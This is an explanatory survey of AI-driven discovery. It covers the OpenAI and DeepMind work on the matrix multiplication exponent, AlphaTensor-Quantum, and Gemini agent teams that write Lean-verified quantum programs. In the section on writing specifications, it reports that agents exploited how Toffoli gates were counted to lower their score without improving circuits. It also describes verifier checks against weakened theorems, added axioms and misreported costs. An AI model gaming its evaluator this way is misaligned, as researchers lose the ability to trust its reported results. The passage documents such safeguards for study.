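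The calculation is almost the product of a 1×2 matrix and a 2×q matrix, which also consists of q sums of two products each. But in that matrix product the factor that changes with i always comes from the second matrix, while in x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ it comes from the second list in one term and from the first list in the other. If this mismatch didn't matter, Strassen's example with q = 3 would give ω < 2.322.

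It did seem to matter, so Strassen devised the laser method to get round it. He combined many copies of the calculation, with its inputs and outputs in all three rotations, to get a huge arrangement of blocks. Each block is a matrix product, but the blocks interfere with one another because they share inputs and outputs. The method multiplies each block by a power of λ, chosen so that most blocks vanish as λ shrinks and those that remain share no inputs or outputs. This is wasteful, because at the tenth power of the calculation the method keeps only 786,432 of about 1.07 billion blocks.

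The resulting bound, in the form given by Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, is

ω ≤ (C − E) / M

Here C is the logarithm of the number of multiplications in the starting calculation, E is the logarithm of the number of separate matrix products that remain, and M is the logarithm of the number of rows in each. For Strassen's example with q = 5, the expression equals (3 log 6 − log 4) / log 5 in the limit of high powers, or just under 2.479.

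In 1990 Coppersmith and Winograd lowered the bound to 2.3755 with a different tensor and a more flexible way of discarding blocks. Every improvement over the next 36 years came from a finer analysis of the same tensor, and together they changed the bound only in the third decimal place.

### The optimisation problem inside it

The latest refinement, combination loss analysis, splits each block into smaller blocks, then splits those again. Each split requires choosing how much of each kind of block to keep. These proportions determine E and M, and therefore the bound.

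Under a 2025 theorem by Alman and colleagues, any set of proportions that satisfies the constraints gives a valid upper bound on ω. This makes choosing the proportions well suited to automated search, because a poor choice only weakens the bound and nobody has to prove that a choice is the best possible. The search is difficult because the number of proportions grows extremely fast with the depth of the splitting.

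*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the upper bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Seven of its ten authors work at DeepMind. The other three, Alman, Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou, had helped set the previous record.

Dupont and colleagues first made a larger version of the problem solvable. The previous record used three levels of splitting, with about 25,000 adjustable parameters. A fourth level raises this to about 7 million. The older program worked through the tree of blocks one node at a time, which is inefficient on a graphics processor because the nodes have different numbers of branches. The researchers added dummy nodes to make the tree more regular, then grouped similar nodes so that the processor could handle them together. The dummy nodes can triple the number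 of parameters, but the parallel processing still makes the program faster overall.

They also replaced the optimiser. Theirs adjusts all the numbers gradually, as in the training of a neural network. Two borrowed techniques keep it within the constraints:

- The softmax function, which is standard in machine learning, turns any list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1.
- The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which is common in the study of optimal transport, computes the one quantity that has no direct formula. The earlier approach had treated it as a further set of unknowns.

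AlphaEvolve was used only at this stage, to edit the optimisation program. Each edited program's score was the bound on ω that it reached after about five hours on one graphics processor. Each new program started from the best solution that its parent had found.

| Stage | Upper bound on ω | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Alman and colleagues (2025) | 2.371339 | |
| Fourth level and new optimiser | about 2.371242 | 0.000097 |
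| AlphaEvolve's changes to the optimiser | 2.371177 | 0.000065 |

AlphaEvolve therefore contributed about 40% of the improvement. Dupont and colleagues don't describe what AlphaEvolve changed or give separate figures for the fourth level and the new optimiser, which depend on each other. They rounded the solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly, so the bound doesn't depend on floating-point arithmetic.

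They describe the improvement as comparable in size to most others of the past 40 years, which is true but reflects how slow progress had become. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent by 0.000162 reduces the number of operations by about 0.2%, ignoring constants. Dupont and colleagues expected larger improvements to need new mathematical ideas.

Zadeh soon improved on their bound within the same framework. Zadeh made related blocks share their parameters, which reduced the search to 212,820 numbers, and rescaled these so that rarely used blocks still received useful adjustments. A separate correction balanced the quantities that were limiting the bound. These changes gave ω < 2.37115924, and the accompanying verifier needs only Python's standard library. Similarly, for small matrices, a purpose-built search without a language model had matched or beaten AlphaEvolve. Zadeh,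 however, relied on Dupont and colleagues' formulation. By the paper's date, 6 October 2026, OpenAI had a much lower bound.

### OpenAI's three preprints

According to Li, OpenAI released three preprints on ω. The first lowered the existing bound slightly through a more intricate analysis within the laser method. The second lowered it to 2.258, and the third proved that ω is at most 9/4 (2.25). Maier dates the second to late September and the third to 2 October, but the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, dates the release of the 9/4 bound to 6 October.

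Li argues that the work's central technique is a new lemma, which Li calls the untwisting lemma. It shows that the mismatch in Strassen's example disappears in the limit. Applying the lemma once to that example, a forty-year-old tensor, with q = 3 gives ω < 2.322. This improves on every bound that mathematicians had obtained from Coppersmith and Winograd's tensor.

The lemma applies to q calculations of the same type that have separate inputs but add their results into the same outputs. Each may arrange those outputs differently, which causes the mismatch. The proof combines the calculations with polynomial multiplication, where exponents add: tʲ · tᵏ = tʲ⁺ᵏ. It assigns a different exponent to each calculation, then uses powers of λ to remove every term whose exponents j and k don't add up to the assigned one.

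This stops the outputs from colliding, because each calculation now has its own power of t. It also makes each calculation part of a larger matrix product, because many pairs j and k add up to the same exponent, turning the calculation into a sum of at least q terms. As a result, 2q runs of the tangled calculation yield q separate, larger products. The lost factor of two stays the same however high a power of the calculation one starts from, so it doesn't affect the matrix multiplication exponent.

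Much of this proof applies the laser method. The new element is the added polynomial multiplication, which Li compares to a catalyst because it makes the step possible and then cancels out. This addition also means that earlier impossibility results do not apply to the argument. In 2015, Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall showed that a broad class of laser-method arguments using Coppersmith and Winograd's tensors could not prove a bound on the exponent below 2.3078.

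### Identities from polynomial multiplication

The second preprint mainly applied its technique to the smallest of Coppersmith and Winograd's tensors, which describes multiplying polynomials and discarding all terms from t³ upwards. The third keeps all the terms.

Multiplying two polynomials with q coefficients each takes q² multiplications by the schoolbook method, but 2q − 1 are enough. One evaluates both polynomials at 2q − 1 points, multiplies the values, and works out the coefficients from the results. To multiply 1 + 2t by 3 + 4t, for example:

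- At t = 0, the product is 1 × 3 = 3.
- At t = 1, it is 3 × 7 = 21.
- At t = −1, it is (−1) × (−1) = 1.

The constant term is 3, the coefficient of t is (21 − 1)/2 = 10, and the coefficient of t² is (21 + 1)/2 − 3 = 8. This gives 3 + 10t + 8t² with three multiplications instead of four, not counting multiplications by fixed numbers.

Polynomial multiplication therefore takes very little computation, and the proof starts from it. To turn it into matrix multiplication, the proof uses two identities, both for products that share a left-hand polynomial. The first replaces two products whose right-hand polynomials have length q with two whose right-hand polynomials have lengths q − 1 and q + 1. The second extracts three short products from one long one, with the roles of an input and the output exchanged in one of the three. Applying the two identities repeatedly shortens the polynomials towards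 length 1, where a polynomial multiplication is already a small matrix multiplication.

OpenAI's original argument proves the bound without constructing an algorithm. It relies on Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, the set of all ways to assign sizes to tensors under certain rules. Strassen had proved that these sizes together determine how much computation a problem requires in the limit, so bounding them all bounds ω. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the techniques in OpenAI's October release, notes that the argument takes 13 pages and gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive.

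### Explicit algorithms by outsiders

Mathematicians reworked the proof within weeks. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system that allows division, including arithmetic modulo 2. It also showed that multiplying an n×√n matrix by a √n×n matrix has an exponent of exactly 2, so the number of operations grows hardly faster than the number of entries in the answer. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) also proved the bound over every field in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, using a tool that Coppersmith and Winograd introduced. On 27 October, Shpilka (2026) supplied an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

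Three days later Pass published a self-contained construction that makes the saving easier to see. Suppose one wants to multiply the same polynomial A by six others, P₁ to P₆. Instead of six multiplications, Pass's method performs five, of A with P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, and so on up to P₅ − zP₆. Shifting the results by successive powers of z and adding them cancels everything in between:

(AP₁ − zAP₂) + z(AP₂ − zAP₃) + … + z⁴(AP₅ − zAP₆) = AP₁ − z⁵AP₆

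If each polynomial has two coefficients, AP₁ occupies positions 0 to 2 and z⁵AP₆ starts at position 5. One can therefore read off AP₁, then subtract it from the first of the five results to find AP₂, and continue to AP₆.

So far there is no net saving, because each combined polynomial is one coefficient longer than the originals. But positions 3 and 4 of the sum are empty. Pass adds a tiny multiple of another polynomial to the inputs, which gives part of a seventh product there without making the inputs longer.

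In general, c multiplications give c + 2 results. Pass multiplies this gain by applying the construction in many variables at once. Further steps turn the construction into a fixed identity for multiplying blocks, like Strassen's but far larger, and the rest is ordinary recursion. For each c, the method reaches any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
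| 2 | 3.000 |
| 5 | 2.495 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

As c grows, the ratio of logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. At c = 10, the exponent is already below the best bound from the laser method.

Nobody will run Pass's algorithm on real hardware, because its constants are enormous. If the constants were equal, an exponent of 2.25 instead of 2.371 would mean about a fifth as many operations for matrices with a million rows. Maier likewise sees no effect on practical computing. The immediate consequences are theoretical, since many algorithms for graphs and linear algebra have running times that depend on ω.

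### A lower bound above 2

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* also proved that the identities behind the 9/4 bound could not give anything lower, but left open whether different identities could. Li pointed out that no known obstacle prevented polynomial multiplication from eventually giving ω = 2.

OpenAI's preprint of 24 November ruled out that possibility by proving that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. Aaronson found the lower bound more shocking than the upper bound. Colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident that ω = 2, and he had not expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP. Earlier lower bounds, such as Bläser's 2.5n², had shown only that the number of multiplications is at least a constant times n², which is compatible with ω = 2.

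The proof, as Maier summarises it, is by contradiction and takes a long detour through a different problem, checking whether all the items in a list are distinct. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to compress certain networks that perform this check, then compress the results repeatedly. By a separate theorem, such networks can't be compressed below a certain limit. Enough rounds of compression would break that limit, so the algorithm can't exist. Most of the 111 pages are about making the compression work.

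The theorem gives only weak lower bounds for small matrices. Since no exponent can be lower than 9/4, a scheme that works recursively on n×n blocks needs at least n^(9/4) multiplications. That means at least 23 for 4×4 matrices and 38 for 5×5, while the best known schemes use 48 and 93. The new bound exceeds 2.5n² only from around 40×40.

### What Lean has checked

OpenAI formalised the result in Lean. Maier read the file that states the theorem and describes it as short and clear. The file defines an algorithm as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one operation, and states that the best achievable exponent is 9/4 over every field. Maier's reading matters because Lean can confirm a proof but can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means.

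Unlike the preprint, the formal version doesn't allow division. This makes little difference, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division can't improve the exponent over infinite fields. The formal version also omits the preprint's bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each particular n.

When Maier wrote on 30 November, no outsider had reported running the check. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported a complete rebuild of the Lean proof (592 files, about 258,000 lines). Two separate checking programs accepted the proof, and the audit found no missing steps or extra assumptions. It also found that the Lean code includes a proof of the theorem about checking lists, for which the preprint relies on companion papers. That removes one of Maier's reservations, at least for the formalised part.

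Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that the proof's section on checking lists also implies a limit on Boolean circuits, the networks of simple logic gates that underlie digital computing. The number of gates a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the length of the list. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind had only been linear and that nobody at OpenAI had noticed the new one. *Go Check Yourself* then formalised the step from OpenAI's networks to ordinary circuits.

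### The model and the people around it

The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the October release, cites OpenAI's description of the papers' author as an unreleased internal model. The index lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including the 9/4 bound, and also covers combinatorics, logic, quantum computing and probability. However it was trained, the model is general within mathematics, unlike AlphaTensor, which was designed around tensors and could not have written most of these papers.

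OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean proof could have problems. In October it withdrew three unformalised manuscripts in algebraic geometry after a sign error was found. The main results on ω have stronger support, because the 9/4 values have Lean proofs and several mathematicians have reproved the upper bound.

How much people guided the model is less clear. It would help to know who chose the problems, how many attempts failed and how much computing the successful ones took. The division of labour is much clearer in the DeepMind paper, where people built the framework, enlarged the problem and wrote the optimiser that AlphaEvolve then improved. The visible human work on OpenAI's results came afterwards, when outsiders isolated the key lemma, extended the bound to other number systems, made the algorithm explicit and found the consequence for circuits.

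### Better scores and new frameworks

AlphaEvolve could not have found the untwisting lemma in the task it was given. Its evaluator calculated a bound from the 2025 theorem of Alman and colleagues, so an edit could improve the score only by finding better proportions for that theorem's formula. A new theorem that extracts more from the same tensor would not have changed the score. A model that writes proofs can propose such a theorem, and a proof checker can accept it even if no one specified the form of the answer in advance.

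OpenAI's three preprints show the difference within one project. Like the August paper, the first stayed with the laser method and gained only a little. The second introduced the new technique and achieved the large drop. The third gained a little more by applying that technique to a better calculation.

The comparison between the two companies' systems is not controlled, because they used different models and probably very different amounts of computing, and nobody asked AlphaEvolve for a proof. *What the Machine Invented* lists older tools that OpenAI's 9/4 proof reuses, including Strassen's asymptotic spectrum and a standard interpolation method for removing small errors. Still, Kauers had said after AlphaTensor that the "game changer" would be a qualitatively new algorithmic idea, and the untwisting lemma seems to qualify. Li shows that it applies well beyond the 9/4 bound. In 2013 Cohn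 and Umans had defined an exponent for a looser version of matrix multiplication, in which each term may carry any nonzero coefficient, but could prove only that it was close to ω. Li uses the lemma to prove in a few lines that the two exponents are equal.

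## Quantum circuits from AlphaTensor-Quantum to teams of Gemini agents (2024–2026)

DeepMind has also used specialised and general systems to design programs for quantum computers. In 2024 it adapted AlphaTensor to remove the operations that take the most resources to run from existing quantum circuits. By November 2026, teams of agents running on Gemini 4, a general model, were writing whole quantum algorithms along with proofs that they work.

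### Qubits and expensive gates

The state of a quantum bit, or qubit, is described by two complex numbers called amplitudes, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Their squared magnitudes are the probabilities of measuring each value. A state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. A quantum circuit is a sequence of gates that change these amplitudes.

Clifford gates and the T gate together can approximate any quantum computation. The Clifford gates include the CNOT, which flips one qubit if another is 1, and the Hadamard gate, which turns a 0 or 1 into an equal superposition of both. The T gate rotates the amplitude for 1 by an eighth of a turn and leaves the amplitude for 0 unchanged. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a quantum computer needs T gates to offer an advantage.

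T gates also account for most of the resources an error-corrected machine uses. The machine protects each logical qubit by spreading it over many physical ones. Clifford gates need relatively few resources under this protection, but each T gate uses up a "magic state" that the machine must prepare separately. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) puts the resources needed for a T gate at about a hundred times those for a CNOT between neighbouring qubits, and therefore counts only T gates.

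### T gates as terms in a tensor

In a circuit of CNOT and T gates, the CNOTs can make a qubit hold the sum, modulo 2, of several input bits. A T gate on that qubit then rotates the amplitude whenever the sum is 1. A list u of zeros and ones records which inputs are in the sum. For example, if a CNOT adds the first of two qubits to the second and a T gate then acts on the second, u is (1, 1).

The circuit's signature tensor has one term for each of its R T gates:

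signature tensor = u⁽¹⁾ ⊗ u⁽¹⁾ ⊗ u⁽¹⁾ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ u⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ u⁽ᴿ⁾ (modulo 2)

Two circuits with the same signature tensor perform the same operation up to Clifford gates, so a decomposition of the tensor with fewer terms gives a circuit with fewer T gates. For example, two T gates in a row on one qubit make a quarter turn, which is a Clifford gate, and their two identical terms sum to zero modulo 2.

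AlphaTensor-Quantum plays AlphaTensor's game of subtracting terms from a tensor until it is zero. Because all three lists in a term are the same, there are 2ᴺ possible moves on N qubits instead of 2³ᴺ. The smaller number of moves and a new network design let it work on tensors up to 72×72×72, compared with 25×25×25 for AlphaTensor's largest matrices.

The designers also added knowledge about quantum hardware that the tensor leaves out. The Toffoli gate, which flips a qubit if two others are both 1, takes seven T gates when built directly. The reason is an identity for three bits, in which ⊕ means addition modulo 2:

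4xyz = x + y + z − (x⊕y) − (x⊕z) − (y⊕z) + (x⊕y⊕z)

Each term on the right corresponds to an eighth of a turn, forwards or backwards. When all three bits are 1, the turns add up to four eighths, which reverses the sign of the amplitude. Otherwise, they cancel. Two Hadamard gates convert this sign change into a Toffoli gate.

With an extra qubit and a measurement, engineers can build the same gate using about the resources of two T gates. Such a shortcut is called a gadget. Every move in the game normally loses one point, but a move that completes a Toffoli gate with the six before it gains four, so the seven moves together lose two points. A similar rule covers a smaller gate. The network learned from these rewards when a gadget was worth extra moves.

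### Benchmark results

Ruiz and colleagues tested AlphaTensor-Quantum with and without gadgets on a standard set of circuits. These are some of the T-gate counts, with each gadget counted at its equivalent cost:

| Circuit | Best earlier method, no gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, no gadgets | Original circuit, with gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, with gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication in a field of 2⁴ elements | 47 | 39 | 32 | 18 |
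| Multiplication in a field of 2¹⁰ elements | 350 | 196 | 200 | 92 |
| Toffoli gate with many controls (Barenco, size 10) | 84 | 83 | 64 | 32 |
| 8-bit adder (split) | 129 | 139 | 114 | 94 |
| Grover search, size 5 (split) | 44 | 152 | 96 | 66 |

Without using gadgets, AlphaTensor-Quantum matched or beat every earlier method on circuits it could handle whole, though it often won by only a single gate. The researchers had to split circuits that needed more than 60 qubits after preparation, and on most of these it did worse than earlier methods. In the journal version of the paper, Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the splitting, since the system still beat the earlier methods on individual pieces.

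The clearest success was multiplication in finite fields, an operation used in quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography. The original circuits for a field of 2ᵐ elements follow the schoolbook method and need m² Toffoli gates. AlphaTensor-Quantum's circuits need roughly m^1.58, the same growth as Karatsuba's classical method, which replaces four half-size multiplications with three. For m from 2 to 5, their Toffoli count equals the best known lower bound for classical circuits, so they are probably optimal.

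AlphaTensor-Quantum matched the best human designs for addition and for parts of a quantum chemistry algorithm. The best human design for addition uses measurements to erase temporary results, which halved the number of T gates compared with the previous best design, from more than a decade earlier. AlphaTensor-Quantum reached the same count from the older circuits in about eight hours, without being given a description of the technique. However, its designers had given it gadgets and a preparation step that also rely on measurements.

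An outside group had some trouble repeating the results. *Reusability Report* (2025) notes that DeepMind hadn't released the code that turns circuits into tensors, or the exact training settings. With gadgets allowed, the group's results for two small circuits had more T gates than DeepMind had reported. In at least one of these cases, the group trained on a single circuit, while DeepMind had trained on a family of related ones, so the test was not an exact repeat.

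### AlphaEvolve's circuits for Willow

DeepMind next applied a general model to quantum circuits through AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly edits programs and scores them. In May 2026, the AlphaEvolve team reported that the system had suggested circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow quantum processor. The team said these circuits had a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones and made the simulations possible on the chip. The announcement doesn't name the molecules or explain how the team measured the error, so the figure is hard to assess.

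### Proof as an evaluator

AlphaEvolve needs a program to score each candidate, which is difficult for large quantum circuits. Simulating 50 qubits in full requires tracking about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, and useful chemistry calculations may need thousands of qubits. Testing smaller versions doesn't guarantee that the full-size circuit works.

In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) replace the simulation with a proof. They built a Lean library that defines quantum programs, including measurements, loops and steps that depend on earlier results. An agent must submit a program together with a proof that it meets the specification.

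The proofs work backwards from the required result. For example, if the last gate flips a qubit that should end at 1, the qubit must be 0 just before that gate. The library has such a rule for every kind of step, and applying the rules in turn gives the condition that must hold at the start. Because measurements are random, a condition can hold to any degree between 0 and 1. After a Hadamard gate acts on a qubit at 0, the condition "a measurement gives 0" holds to degree ½.

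Agents can prove that a subroutine works for every input without listing the amplitudes, then use that theorem wherever the subroutine appears. The library also counts gates from the structure of the program. For example, one of the chemistry circuits repeats a step of about 30,000 T gates some 3.3 million times, and multiplying the two numbers gives almost the whole gate count. The evaluator returns the proved gate count if the proof passes and rejects the program otherwise, so the search has a number to minimise even though nobody can run the circuit.

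The proof can leave out details that a machine would need. In that chemistry circuit, the agents proved that suitable angles exist for more than three million rotations, but nobody has calculated them. The angles for the human-designed circuit used for comparison haven't been calculated either.

Other groups did similar work. In *QEDIA*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to build a Lean library and verify standard quantum programs. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) offers a framework for agents that write quantum algorithms.

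### Writing the specification

Each problem starts with a file that states the theorem to prove and defines the cost, with blanks for the program and its proof. The file stays fixed while the agents work. A separate verifier rebuilds every submission in a clean environment and checks that the theorem and all its definitions are unchanged, that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, and that the claimed cost matches the proved one. Agents might otherwise weaken the theorem, add axioms that make the proof easier, or misreport the cost.

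These checks can't show whether the specification describes the right task. One task was to estimate a molecule's lowest energy. If the specification had covered only that energy, a circuit with no gates could have passed by always returning a number fixed in advance. The researchers therefore required the same circuit to work for every energy level in a certain range. In another case, agents exploited the way the specification counted Toffoli gates to lower their score without improving the circuit, so the specification had to change.

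People therefore did much of their work before the search began. They built the library, chose the problems, wrote the specifications and set up the agents. Shirobokov and colleagues report that they didn't supply ideas for solutions or steer the research as it ran. Afterwards, they worked out how the winning circuits save gates.

### How the agent teams shared results

Each researcher ran a separate team, which could be a single agent or a hierarchy with specialists in circuit design, error analysis and Lean proofs. The teams exchanged work in two ways:

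- A shared wiki held the best verified solution, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on promising ideas and dead ends. A new solution normally had to cut the cost by at least 5% to replace the old one.
- Every four hours, the agents held a "conference" on a forum, where they proposed unproved ideas and criticised one another's claims.

On the photochemistry problem, the record passed between teams eight times after the first team's initial run. The largest single improvement, a 34% cut in cost, began as one team's conference proposal, which another team refined and proved.

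Across the three scientific problems, Shirobokov and colleagues attribute 61% of the improvement to ideas from within a team, 15% to the wiki and 24% to conferences, measured once both channels were in use. The share from other teams ranged from 13% to 63%. These figures show where ideas came from, but not how well isolated teams would have done with the same computing budget.

### Faster search

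Grover's algorithm is a quantum method for finding a marked item among N possibilities with about √N queries, while an ordinary search needs a number proportional to N. The agents worked on a version that makes m queries at once when k items are marked, and considered 121 combinations of m and k, with m and k each at most 1,024.

The agents' method needs about 0.82 times the standard number of rounds to find any one marked item. When m and k are both at least 2, the best published methods need between 0.94 and almost 1 times that number, so the gain is up to 1.22-fold. The gain reaches 2.57-fold for finding all the marked items. No quantum method can improve on √N growth, so the agents could improve only the constant factor. Some of the gain comes from combining published methods, but the agents also found new quantum steps. The results hold for all sufficiently large N, which no set of simulations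 could establish.

### Arithmetic, fusion and chemistry

For the other four problems, the cost is the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates.

| Problem | Baseline qubits | Baseline T gates | Agents' qubits | Agents' T gates | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | 245 | 440,576 | 100 | 3,698 | 290-fold |
| Fusion: an alpha particle slowing down in fuel | 5,650 | 9.59 × 10¹¹ | 4,338 | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 11.8-fold |
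| Photochemistry: C₂₃H₂₀N₃O for one femtosecond | 6,198 | 8.04 × 10¹¹ | 6,033 | 1.00 × 10¹¹ | 8.2-fold |
| Drug metabolism: an enzyme's reactive state | 481 | 2.26 × 10⁹ | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 2.5-fold |

The arcsine result shows the largest improvement, but against the weakest baseline, a 2018 design. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that a recent square-root circuit could reduce the baseline's resource use by up to a factor of three, which would lower the gain to about 100-fold. The agents' circuit is also more accurate than the baseline.

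Most of the arcsine gain also came before the proofs, so numerical testing, where it is possible, can evidently produce most of the improvement. The agents first used a restricted set of gates that an ordinary computer can test quickly, one input at a time. This search reduced the cost to 498,168, about 217 times lower than the baseline. Work in Lean then lowered it to 415,200 with similar gates, and to 369,800 with gates that the fast test couldn't handle.

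The fusion problem involves 218 electrons, 216 fixed protons and one alpha particle. Much of the saving comes from the physical rule that no more than two electrons can share a point in space. With n electrons on a point, the circuit needs the value 1 − n, which equals cos(πn/2) when n is 0, 1 or 2. The cosine is easy to produce and never exceeds 1 in size, so the circuit needs far fewer repetitions. The cosine would give the wrong interaction for three electrons on one point, but the agents proved that this can't happen in any state the specification allows.

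The photochemistry circuit treats all 47 nuclei and 187 electrons as quantum particles. To calculate the force between two of them, the baseline swaps their coordinates into fixed positions and back. The agents' circuit copies the coordinates into spare qubits, which it can clear with little computation. It also replaces a resource-intensive multiplication with comparisons and a lookup table.

The enzyme, cytochrome P450, breaks down most human medicines. The agents developed a known idea, giving each term of the calculation its own qubit instead of storing the term's number in binary. Earlier researchers had found this encoding slightly worse than the baseline and suggested mixing the two encodings, which the agents did. Classical computers can now solve this model of the enzyme, so it serves mainly as a benchmark for larger models that they can't solve.

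For both chemistry problems, the researchers added later improvements to the published baselines before comparing their own results with them. Compared with the original published estimate, the enzyme result would have been about a fivefold reduction. All three simulations are still far beyond what the first error-corrected machines are expected to handle.

### Why the numbers can't be compared directly

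AlphaTensor-Quantum and the Gemini agents both reduce the number of T gates, but they solve different problems.

| | AlphaTensor-Quantum | Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A complete circuit | A formal statement of the task |
| Freedom | Must preserve the circuit's exact operation | May change the whole algorithm, within any error the task allows |
| Cost measure | T gates only | Logical qubits × T gates, or rounds of queries |
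| Cost of a Toffoli gate | 2 T gates with gadgets | 4 T gates |
| Largest circuit | 72 qubits after preparation | 6,033 qubits |

Much of the agents' reduction in the fusion algorithm comes from changing how it represents the electrons. AlphaTensor-Quantum couldn't make that change because it has to preserve the operation it receives. The agents' 11.8-fold reduction is therefore not evidence that they optimise circuits better than AlphaTensor-Quantum, which halved the resources needed for many circuits. The two approaches might work together, with agents designing the algorithm and AlphaTensor-Quantum removing T gates from its smaller parts.

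## Whether general models have absorbed specialised discovery

General models have absorbed specialised discovery if they can now do, alone or in a harness, what once needed a system built for the purpose. People who believe this has happened may be making any of four claims:

1. General systems match specialised ones on the same target.
2. One set of model weights serves many problems.
3. Problem-specific engineering disappears.
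4. Specialised systems cease to be competitive.

The first claim holds in most of the few cases that allow a direct comparison, and the second is well supported. The third is false, though people now do a different kind of engineering and often less of it. The fourth is true of only some problems.

| System | Model weights | Representation | Training for the problem | Evaluator | Human work | Range of problems | Does a specialised rival still win? |
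|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Trained from scratch on tensors | Tensor | About a week on 64 TPU cores | Exact check of the decomposition | Game, network, symmetries, synthetic examples | Matrix products up to 5×5 and related operations | Yes, flip graphs on several sizes |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Trained from scratch on assembly code | Processor instructions | Yes | Tests on every input order; running time | Game, network, rules for moves | Short sorts, hashing, decoding | Exhaustive search is faster for fixed lengths, but can't handle variable ones |
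| FunSearch (2023) | General code model | One Python function | None | Written for each problem | Skeleton and evaluator | Four kinds of problem at first | Not in a test against a SAT solver |
| AlphaTensor-Quantum (2024) | Trained from scratch on tensors | Signature tensor of a circuit | Yes | Exact check; count of T gates | New network, gadgets, circuit preparation | T gates in circuits of up to 72 qubits | Yes, on most circuits too large to handle whole |
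| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Gemini | Whole files of code | None reported | Written for each problem | Evaluator, starting program, advice | Over 50 mathematical problems, data centres, chips, business software | Yes, on 6×6 matrices and within the laser method |
| OpenAI's proof-writing model (2026) | Unreleased, general within mathematics | Written proofs, some also in Lean | Undisclosed | Lean and mathematicians | Largely undisclosed | Many areas of mathematics and computer science | Not on ω |
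| Gemini agents (2026) | Gemini 4 | Quantum program with a Lean proof | None reported | Lean, with a fixed specification | Lean library, specifications, choice of problems | Five quantum computing tasks | No direct test |

### Results on the same target

Matrix multiplication allows the most direct comparison of the two systems. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaEvolve needs fewer multiplications than AlphaTensor for several sizes, including 4×4. But its 4×4 scheme doesn't work modulo 2, unlike AlphaTensor's best-known scheme. So the general system has overtaken the specialised one only in ordinary arithmetic, which is the more useful kind.

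In another direct test, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres beat a deep reinforcement learning approach. There is no comparable test for AlphaDev's sorting routines or for removing T gates from a given circuit.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students, offers a comparison from outside algorithm discovery. DeepMind attempted the 2024 problems with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) explains that AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game. Each move is a tactic, a short command that changes what remains to be proved. AlphaProof loses one point for each move, which favours short proofs. If the proof splits into several parts, only the longest part counts towards the score. AlphaProof chooses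 its moves with AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It learned first from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. A version of Gemini then translated about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements for it to practise on. Many translations may have been inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. This training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. When AlphaProof got stuck on a hard problem, it could train further on variants, such as simpler or more general versions.

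AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including the hardest problem in the contest. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem, because Lean's mathematical library was poorly suited to Olympiad geometry. Together, the two systems reached a silver medallist's score after several days of computation.

In 2025, Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard, as Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, recounts in an interview with a Google executive (Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). One general model had thus replaced two specialised systems and done better, though on a different year's problems. VideoToBlog, in a write-up of an interview with Pushmeet Kohli, adds that Deep Think takes problems in ordinary English. (Hassabis describes it as translating problems into a formal language, but the paper cited for this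 is the one on AlphaProof.)

The Olympiad is good evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't show that the specialised systems were unnecessary. According to the same write-up, DeepMind used lessons and training data from AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry to build Deep Think. A system that produces proofs in Lean can supply a general model with many worked examples that are certain to be correct. Nobody has published a test of how well Deep Think would have done without the two earlier systems.

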